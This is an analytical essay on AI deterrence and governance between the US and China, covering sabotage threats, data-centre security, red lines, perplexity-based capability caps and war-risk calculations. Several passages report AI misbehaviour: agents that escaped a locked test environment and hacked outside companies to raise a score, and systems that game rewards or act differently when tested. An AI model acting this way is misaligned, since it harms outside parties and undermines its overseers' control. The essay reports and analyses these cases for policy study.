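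An underground data centre would be about as easy to spot as a radar. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Better computer security can't be seen from above, and companies have ordinary reasons to want it, so a ban on fortification could cover construction but would have trouble covering software. Daley also points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability, which a state hoping for a monopoly on superintelligence would not accept.

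No such understanding exists, and events are moving in the opposite direction. The United Arab Emirates has considered underground data centres since the Iranian attacks, and RAND researchers advise the United States to disperse and harden its AI industry.

### Can a project be open to rivals but closed to thieves?

A project that rivals can spy on and sabotage is also easier for criminals to rob. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a middle level of security, strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees but not the best foreign intelligence agencies. They think stopping those agencies would take years of extreme effort. It would also mean removing many foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Delaney says people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest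 of five levels of AI security, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. People who prefer the race should do roughly the opposite and harden data centres in advance.

The middle level may be hard to find because it depends on a wide gap between the abilities of a superpower's hackers and those of a criminal gang, and AI that is good at hacking could narrow that gap. Stolen models can also be stolen again. If the original has a 2% chance of leaking to criminals each year, and three foreign governments each hold a copy that they guard equally well, the annual chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. A public leak of a model that could help make biological weapons could not be undone.

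Weak security could also shorten the time available for alignment, which lasts only while people can contain the AI systems they work with. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies in order to score better on a test. Some of the barriers that keep spies out also keep an AI in, so a company that left its network open to reassure China might make it easier for its own AI to get out.

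A company might be able to guard its model weights closely while keeping them in a data centre that rivals could still destroy. This would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also prevent covert sabotage and leave missiles as the main threat, making any enforcement much more dangerous. Rivals would also no longer be able to see most of what the project was doing. Inspections and an off-switch could in principle replace both spying and covert sabotage. Without them, states would have to choose between better protection against theft and a lower risk of missile strikes.

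### An earlier red line

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis prefers a red line at chip production or concentrated computing power, which would avoid much of the inspection problem. He aims to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM tries to deter states already pursuing it. A red line at chip production would affect alignment research differently from one at concentrated computing power.

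If states stopped making advanced chips, they would keep the chips and AI labour they already had. But researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. If better methods doubled what each chip could do every year, the existing stock would do eight times as much after three years, and states would need to move the line again. Another difficulty is that most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan, so a Chinese threat to disable chip production would be a threat against Taiwan, which the two powers are already most likely to fight over.

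A limit on concentration would break up or forbid the biggest data centres. Automated alignment research could continue, because copies of an existing model can work at separate sites. In the earlier example, 10,000 AI researchers used 80,000 chips. If each site were limited to 20,000 chips, they would fit in four sites. Training a much larger model across scattered sites would be harder, so the limit would restrict the training of future models more than the use of existing ones.

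A lot therefore depends on when states draw the line. A line drawn in 2020 would have prevented the models that now help with research, whereas one drawn at the end of 2026 would let alignment researchers keep using them. But researchers who want to make AI more capable could keep using them too, and four small sites could house the start of a recursion as easily as an alignment laboratory. A nationwide limit low enough to rule that out would also take away most of the alignment labour.

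### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced agreements to talk, but no limits on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China in September, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on the channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's name suggests more than the White House meant by it, since according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House was using "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence".

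In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan compares the two governments' written accounts of the September meeting. In its account, the US government announced the dialogue and the channel. According to the Chinese account, the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", should jointly prevent its misuse and must keep it under human control. The call for human control resembles their 2024 agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

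When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

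BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met. This discussion is not enough to establish a red line, because the governments have not said publicly what capability would alarm them or how they would respond.

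Lonergan regards the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

Even a modest communication channel could matter when a government is close to attacking. Suppose it puts the chance that a rival is about to break out at 45%, above its strike threshold of 40%, and asks for an explanation. An innocent rival could give a convincing one 90% of the time, and a guilty rival 60% of the time. If the explanation is convincing, the government should lower its estimate to (0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.9), or about 35%, and hold back. If a guilty rival can also convince it 90% of the time,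 the estimate should stay at 45%. The channel is therefore most useful when the other side can check some of what it is told. It would be better suited to an accident like the misidentified Chinese ship than to a secret recursion.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes something closer to an agreed ceiling, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

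OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a floor on perplexity. Such a floor has a clear advantage over a limit on computation because perplexity reflects gains from using computation more efficiently, which a count of chips misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from these gains.

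Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but had three objections to using pretraining loss as the limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That model had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for overall capability against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

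Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Companies usually want their models to look good on tests, but under a cap they would want the opposite. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

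One estimate of how much time a cap might add comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, an alignment window that would have lasted 12 months would last about 23 (range 16 to 34). Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and the real gain would probably be smaller because companies under a cap would work harder on other ways to improve capability.

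Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Checking would be even harder between states, because a rival government cannot measure the perplexity of a model it has no access to. The limit would therefore need inspectors or a great deal of trust.

### Does fear of sabotage lead to an agreement?

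Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation" because fear of sabotage would give states a strong reason to set up verification. The tools states built to watch and restrain each other could later be used to enforce a formal agreement. Daley warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, but this does not contradict Hendrycks and Khoja, because in their account the threat of sabotage creates that interest.

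Suppose the leading state values winning the race at 100, losing at 0, and an agreed ceiling at 40. If it has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 and it refuses to agree. If threats of sabotage cut its chance to 30%, racing is worth 30 and it signs. But if inspections would also show rivals where to strike, and the state counts this as a loss of 15, the agreement is worth 25 and it races. A state that used the months of negotiation to harden its data centres would raise its chance of winning again and have even less reason to sign.

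The Cold War offers some evidence that fear can produce agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. But unlike either of these, an agreed ceiling on AI would probably depend on inspectors.

In 2026, public calls for an agreement on AI have come more from fear of losing control of it than from fear of sabotage. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their statement did not ask for a pause, only for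 the ability to slow down if necessary, because no company or country wants to do so alone. These requests from people in the industry do not commit any government, but they show that work on verification can begin without threats of sabotage.

Threats of sabotage might make an agreement harder to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers as calling the threat "unilateral and coercive", and reply that the bid for dominance is the real coercion and the threat is self-defence. Both governments would no doubt say the same about their own threats. Delaney notes that backing down could look weak and so strengthen the hawks, but that a government could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. Leaders who privately feared sabotage could then sign an agreement without appearing to give in, unless the rival had made its threats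 so publicly that nobody believed the leaders' explanation.

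## Is the extra time worth the risk of war?

Inspections, joint off-switches and remote data centres could make a standoff over AI less dangerous, but some risk of war would remain. Anyone who wants to encourage the standoff has to weigh that risk against a better chance of making AI safe. Delaney does this by comparing three scenarios:

1. Sabotage escalates into a nuclear war between the United States and China. Its value depends on how bad such a war would be, especially for the long-term future.
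2. Sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown. Its value is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share.
3. China does not resort to sabotage, and the United States races to superintelligence alone. Its value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

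He recognises that milder outcomes, such as a limited war, are possible. He gives no numbers for the scenarios, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 50% in a race and 70% under the ceiling. Success is worth 1 whichever country leads, while failure and war are both worth 0. If *q* is the risk of war that the ceiling adds, the ceiling is better when

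(1 − *q*) × 0.7 > 0.5, or *q* < 1 − 0.5/0.7, which is about 29%.

If the extra time raises the chance of success only to 55%, the limit falls to about 9%. These limits apply to the total risk over the ceiling's lifetime, so the 23% risk in the earlier five-year example would be acceptable in the first case and far too high in the second.

A war might also leave something worth having. Suppose civilisation would keep 60% of its value, and the survivors would later have the same 50% chance of solving alignment as in a race. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If *a* is the chance of success in a race, *b* the chance under the ceiling and *w* the value of war, the limit becomes

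*q* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *w*) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%.

Threats of sabotage can also fail without causing a war, and the race then continues. Delaney's estimates imply a 25% chance that serious sabotage makes the United States back down and a 17% chance that it doesn't. With the first set of numbers, each success adds 0.2 and each ruinous war subtracts 0.5. The threats are then worth the risk as long as fewer than 60% of the confrontations in which the United States refuses to back down end in ruinous war. If the ceiling raises the chance of solving alignment by only five percentage points, that threshold falls to 15%. The smaller gain seems closer to what Delaney had in mind, because he counts any delay of six months or more as a success.

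### Which of these numbers have evidence behind them?

Researchers have some evidence, mostly from models of AI progress, about how much time a slowdown would add. Whether that time is worth the risk of war depends heavily on how much it would raise the chance of solving alignment, and they have much less evidence about that.

AI systems already show misalignment. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to systems that notice when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. But this doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

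*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% with the most political will to prevent it and 75% with almost no effort. If a ceiling could move the world from the worst case to the best, the chance of avoiding takeover would rise from 25% to 93%, and a risk of war of up to 73% would be tolerable. However, the best case assumes that governments want to make AI safe, and fear of sabotage doesn't make them want that.

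A lower estimate of the risk from racing makes the ceiling much less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. This figure is based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If the figure is right, even a ceiling that guaranteed alignment would not be worth more than a 15% risk of ruinous war. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but nobody has been able to test whether those beliefs are correct.

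The risk of war is also hard to estimate, because no nuclear power has yet tried to disable another's leading AI project. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would start a preventive war. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

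If leaders think superintelligence is fiction, war is less likely, but the ceiling is also weaker because they have no reason to threaten anyone over it. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that leaders dismiss superintelligence when estimating the risk of war, but fear it when estimating how much their threats would restrain AI development.

### How long should the ceiling last?

A delay does harm even in peacetime. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and reduce other threats to civilisation, so people would go on dying of things it could have prevented. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI is 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold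 is near the low end of that range if the aim is to protect civilisation's future, and near the high end if the aim is to protect the people alive today.

He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. But he is describing an idealised pause that states can start and stop rationally, with no serious side effects. A ceiling that depends on threats of sabotage has to do better, because each year under it also brings a risk of war.

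Suppose the chance of solving alignment starts at 50% and rises to 58% after a year under the ceiling, then to 63%, 66%, 68% and 69% over the next four years as researchers run out of easy problems. If the risk of war is 2% a year, the ceiling is worth keeping for four years. In the fifth year, the chance of solving alignment would rise from 68% to 69%, but a 2% risk of losing everything would reduce the overall chance of success to 67.6%. If the risk of war is 5% a year, the ceiling is worth keeping for only two years.

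Governments could follow this advice under an agreement, but would find it much harder under mutual threats. The first state to decide it had learned enough would have to cross the red line, and its rivals might attack it for doing so. The ceiling could therefore last too long, or end in the war that leaving it was meant to avoid.

### MIRI's comparison of four regimes

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, compare a regime like MAIM, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", with three alternatives. In "Light-Touch", companies develop AI with little government involvement, much as they did when Barnett and Scher were writing. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere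 and eventually use them.

| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |

Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher don't rank the regimes, but Threat of Sabotage arguably comes second. It is at least as good as the national project in every column and better in two. It is better than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse but worse on war. Barnett and Scher still call all three regimes without a halt, including this one, "reckless and dangerous".

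They credit mutual sabotage threats with slowing AI down while requiring little cooperation. They still see a moderate risk of losing control, because two countries that had stopped fearing each other might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. They rate the risk of war as high because sabotage can escalate. They are also unsure that the regime would be stable, since rivals would always have to notice and stop a dangerous project before its owner could finish it. Repeated sabotage might stop working as each side used up its methods and strengthened its defences.

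Two researchers who already favoured a halt made these ratings, so their reasons deserve more weight than the ratings themselves. Replacing Light-Touch with Threat of Sabotage would lower the risk of losing control from high to moderate and raise the risk of war from moderate to high. Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of each change, which the ratings don't show.

### Slowing both sides down or speeding both up

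A state that races tries to go faster than its rival, which will probably speed up in response. Under MAIM, both states slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore don't count MAIM as a form of racing, even though both strategies involve trying to hold a rival back.

The difference matters for alignment because researchers can learn from each generation of AI only while it is the best available. If racing doubles the speed of development, they get half as long with each one. Competition would also draw people and AI labour away from safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety tests are of little use in a race, since learning that a system is dangerous doesn't help if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

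Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust a prisoner's dilemma to show how the risks of racing change a state's incentives. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate rivals who can steal its models or sabotage its projects. If its rival holds back, a state then gains nothing by racing, and any further threat of sabotage would make racing the worse choice.

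They are much less sure that deterrence is safe. An open race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they say they cannot determine whether it does so more than deterrence. This matters a great deal to the break-even calculation, which assumed that a race carries no risk of war. If a race has a 20% chance of ending in ruinous war, its value falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the ceiling is better as long as its own risk of ruinous war is below about 43%.

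Deterrence might also make AI harder to align. If it lasted for years, states would want AI systems that could police their rivals and prevail over them, and training for this could encourage AI to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states would want such systems even without deterrence, so they can't say whether it would increase the risk overall. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually allow dangerous AI development without big data centres. They conclude that deterrence deserves further study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seems imminent, but they prefer cooperation.

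### The alternatives on the same terms

The table below extends the calculation to other policies, using invented figures. The last column is the chance of both avoiding war and solving alignment.

| Policy | Chance of solving alignment without a war | Risk of war | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Race behind hardened sites, with threats of retaliation | 50% | 20% | 40% |
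| Voluntary pacing by developers | 52% | 10% | 47% |
| Sabotage-enforced ceiling | 70% | 25% | 53% |
| Negotiated halt | 80% | 5% | 76% |

**Racing behind hardened sites**, Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM, would rank below the ceiling on these numbers even with no risk of war, because it adds no time for alignment. They might object to the higher risk of war the table gives it, but lowering that risk would not change the ranking. The case for the policy has to rest on something else, such as their point that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

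**Voluntary pacing** gains little time, but it gives rivals no new reason to attack, and developers can combine it with any of the other policies. Its main weakness is that it does not bind anyone else.

A **negotiated halt** does best in the table because governments that had agreed to stop for safety reasons would probably use the time to work on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a staged agreement that includes ways to find and monitor existing AI chips. The halt might have to last for decades.

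The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a full stop. In its *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. They would raise a shared limit on AI capability until AI matched the best human experts, then hold it there for about ten years while those systems worked on alignment.

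Cheating could shorten that window. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Carlsmith is less confident about long pauses, because if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a project with 1% of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in about four and a half years. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because catching up with a paused leader is easier than overpowering it. Research would also probably slow during a pause. Still, both estimates suggest that a halt would not be safe indefinitely.

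It might not do away with threats either. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of MAIM, among the plan's main ideas. The 5% risk of war in the table may therefore be too low.

The larger problem is getting an agreement at all. If the alternative is an open race, the halt adds 31 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and the ceiling adds about 7.5. Pursuing the ceiling is then the better choice only if it is more than four times as likely as the halt to come about.

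Roussel and colleagues use game theory to examine when governments would choose to pause out of self-interest. A simplified version of their argument gives victory a value of 1, defeat a value of 0 and catastrophe a value of −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone and is sure to finish first, it has an 85% chance of a safe victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing is better when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is less than 0.5, which means the catastrophe must be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

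In Roussel and colleagues' full model, both states pause anyway under some conditions, and under others they pause if they trust each other. In either case, threats of sabotage would add a risk of war for little benefit. The threats could do more good where both states would otherwise race, or where the leader would pause but the state behind would use the pause to overtake it. The researchers think the conditions for a halt are limited at present but improving as concern about AI grows.

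### How the answer depends on a person's views

People can agree about how MAIM works and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. This table uses the first calculation, in which a race carries no risk of war, and changes one view at a time. A future that the United States dominates is worth 1.

| View | Success in a race | Success under the ceiling | Value of a shared future | Value of war | Highest acceptable risk of war |
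|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0 | 29% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 90% | 95% | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Alignment needs a long pause | 5% | 30% | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Extra time doesn't help | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 | None |
| Civilisation would partly recover from war | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| A shared future is somewhat worse | 50% | 70% | 0.8 | 0 | 11% |
| A shared future is much worse | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 0 | None |
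| A shared future is better | 50% | 70% | 1.25 | 0 | 43% |

Pessimism about alignment is a reason to support the ceiling only if more time would help solve the problem. Delaney says that if alignment is nearly impossible without a major pause, forcing the United States to slow down is imperative, even if that means some physical strikes and a risk of escalation. Someone who thinks today's researchers could not solve alignment however long they had does not have this reason to accept a war, unless they would use the delay for something else.

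Views about nuclear war can matter just as much. Someone who expects a nuclear winter to end civilisation will put avoiding escalation first, while someone who expects a recovery will accept more risk. But anyone expecting a recovery still has to consider what happens to AI after the war. If the survivors restarted the AI race with less trust and weaker institutions, their chance of solving alignment could be well below 50%, in which case war would be worth less than 0.3.

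How much to value a shared future is partly a moral and political question. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could cause democracies to lose their lead and, in the worst case, allow permanent authoritarian rule. In the comparison of policies, someone who valued a shared future at 0.7 would put the ceiling at 37%, below an open race. The negotiated halt would still come first, at 53%. Someone who distrusted any country with unchecked power, including the United States, would value a shared future more and accept a greater risk to get one.

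### What is worth doing on every view

Some of Delaney's advice depends on which future a person prefers. Those who favour MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of a race and prepare plans that give leaders better options in a crisis. Those who favour an American race should try to convince China that the United States won't crush it, and should commit to severe retaliation against sabotage. He recommends three measures to both groups:

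- research on verification, so that governments could enforce a pause or other limits if they needed to
- technical research on alignment and robustness, which would shorten the pause they needed
- making the risks of AI more prominent to the US government, so that it monitors and regulates AI research at home more closely

Alignment research has the clearest case because it could help with or without the ceiling. If it raised the chance of success from 50% to 60% in a race and from 70% to 75% under the ceiling, the highest acceptable risk of war would fall from 29% to 20%, because there would be less reason to gamble on a standoff. Verification research could make a negotiated halt more likely and help a government avoid attacking a harmless project by mistake.

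Raising awareness is less certain to help. A government that took superintelligence seriously might restrain its own companies, as Delaney hopes, but it would also have a stronger motive to attack a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues think that disbelief in superintelligence currently makes preventive war less likely.
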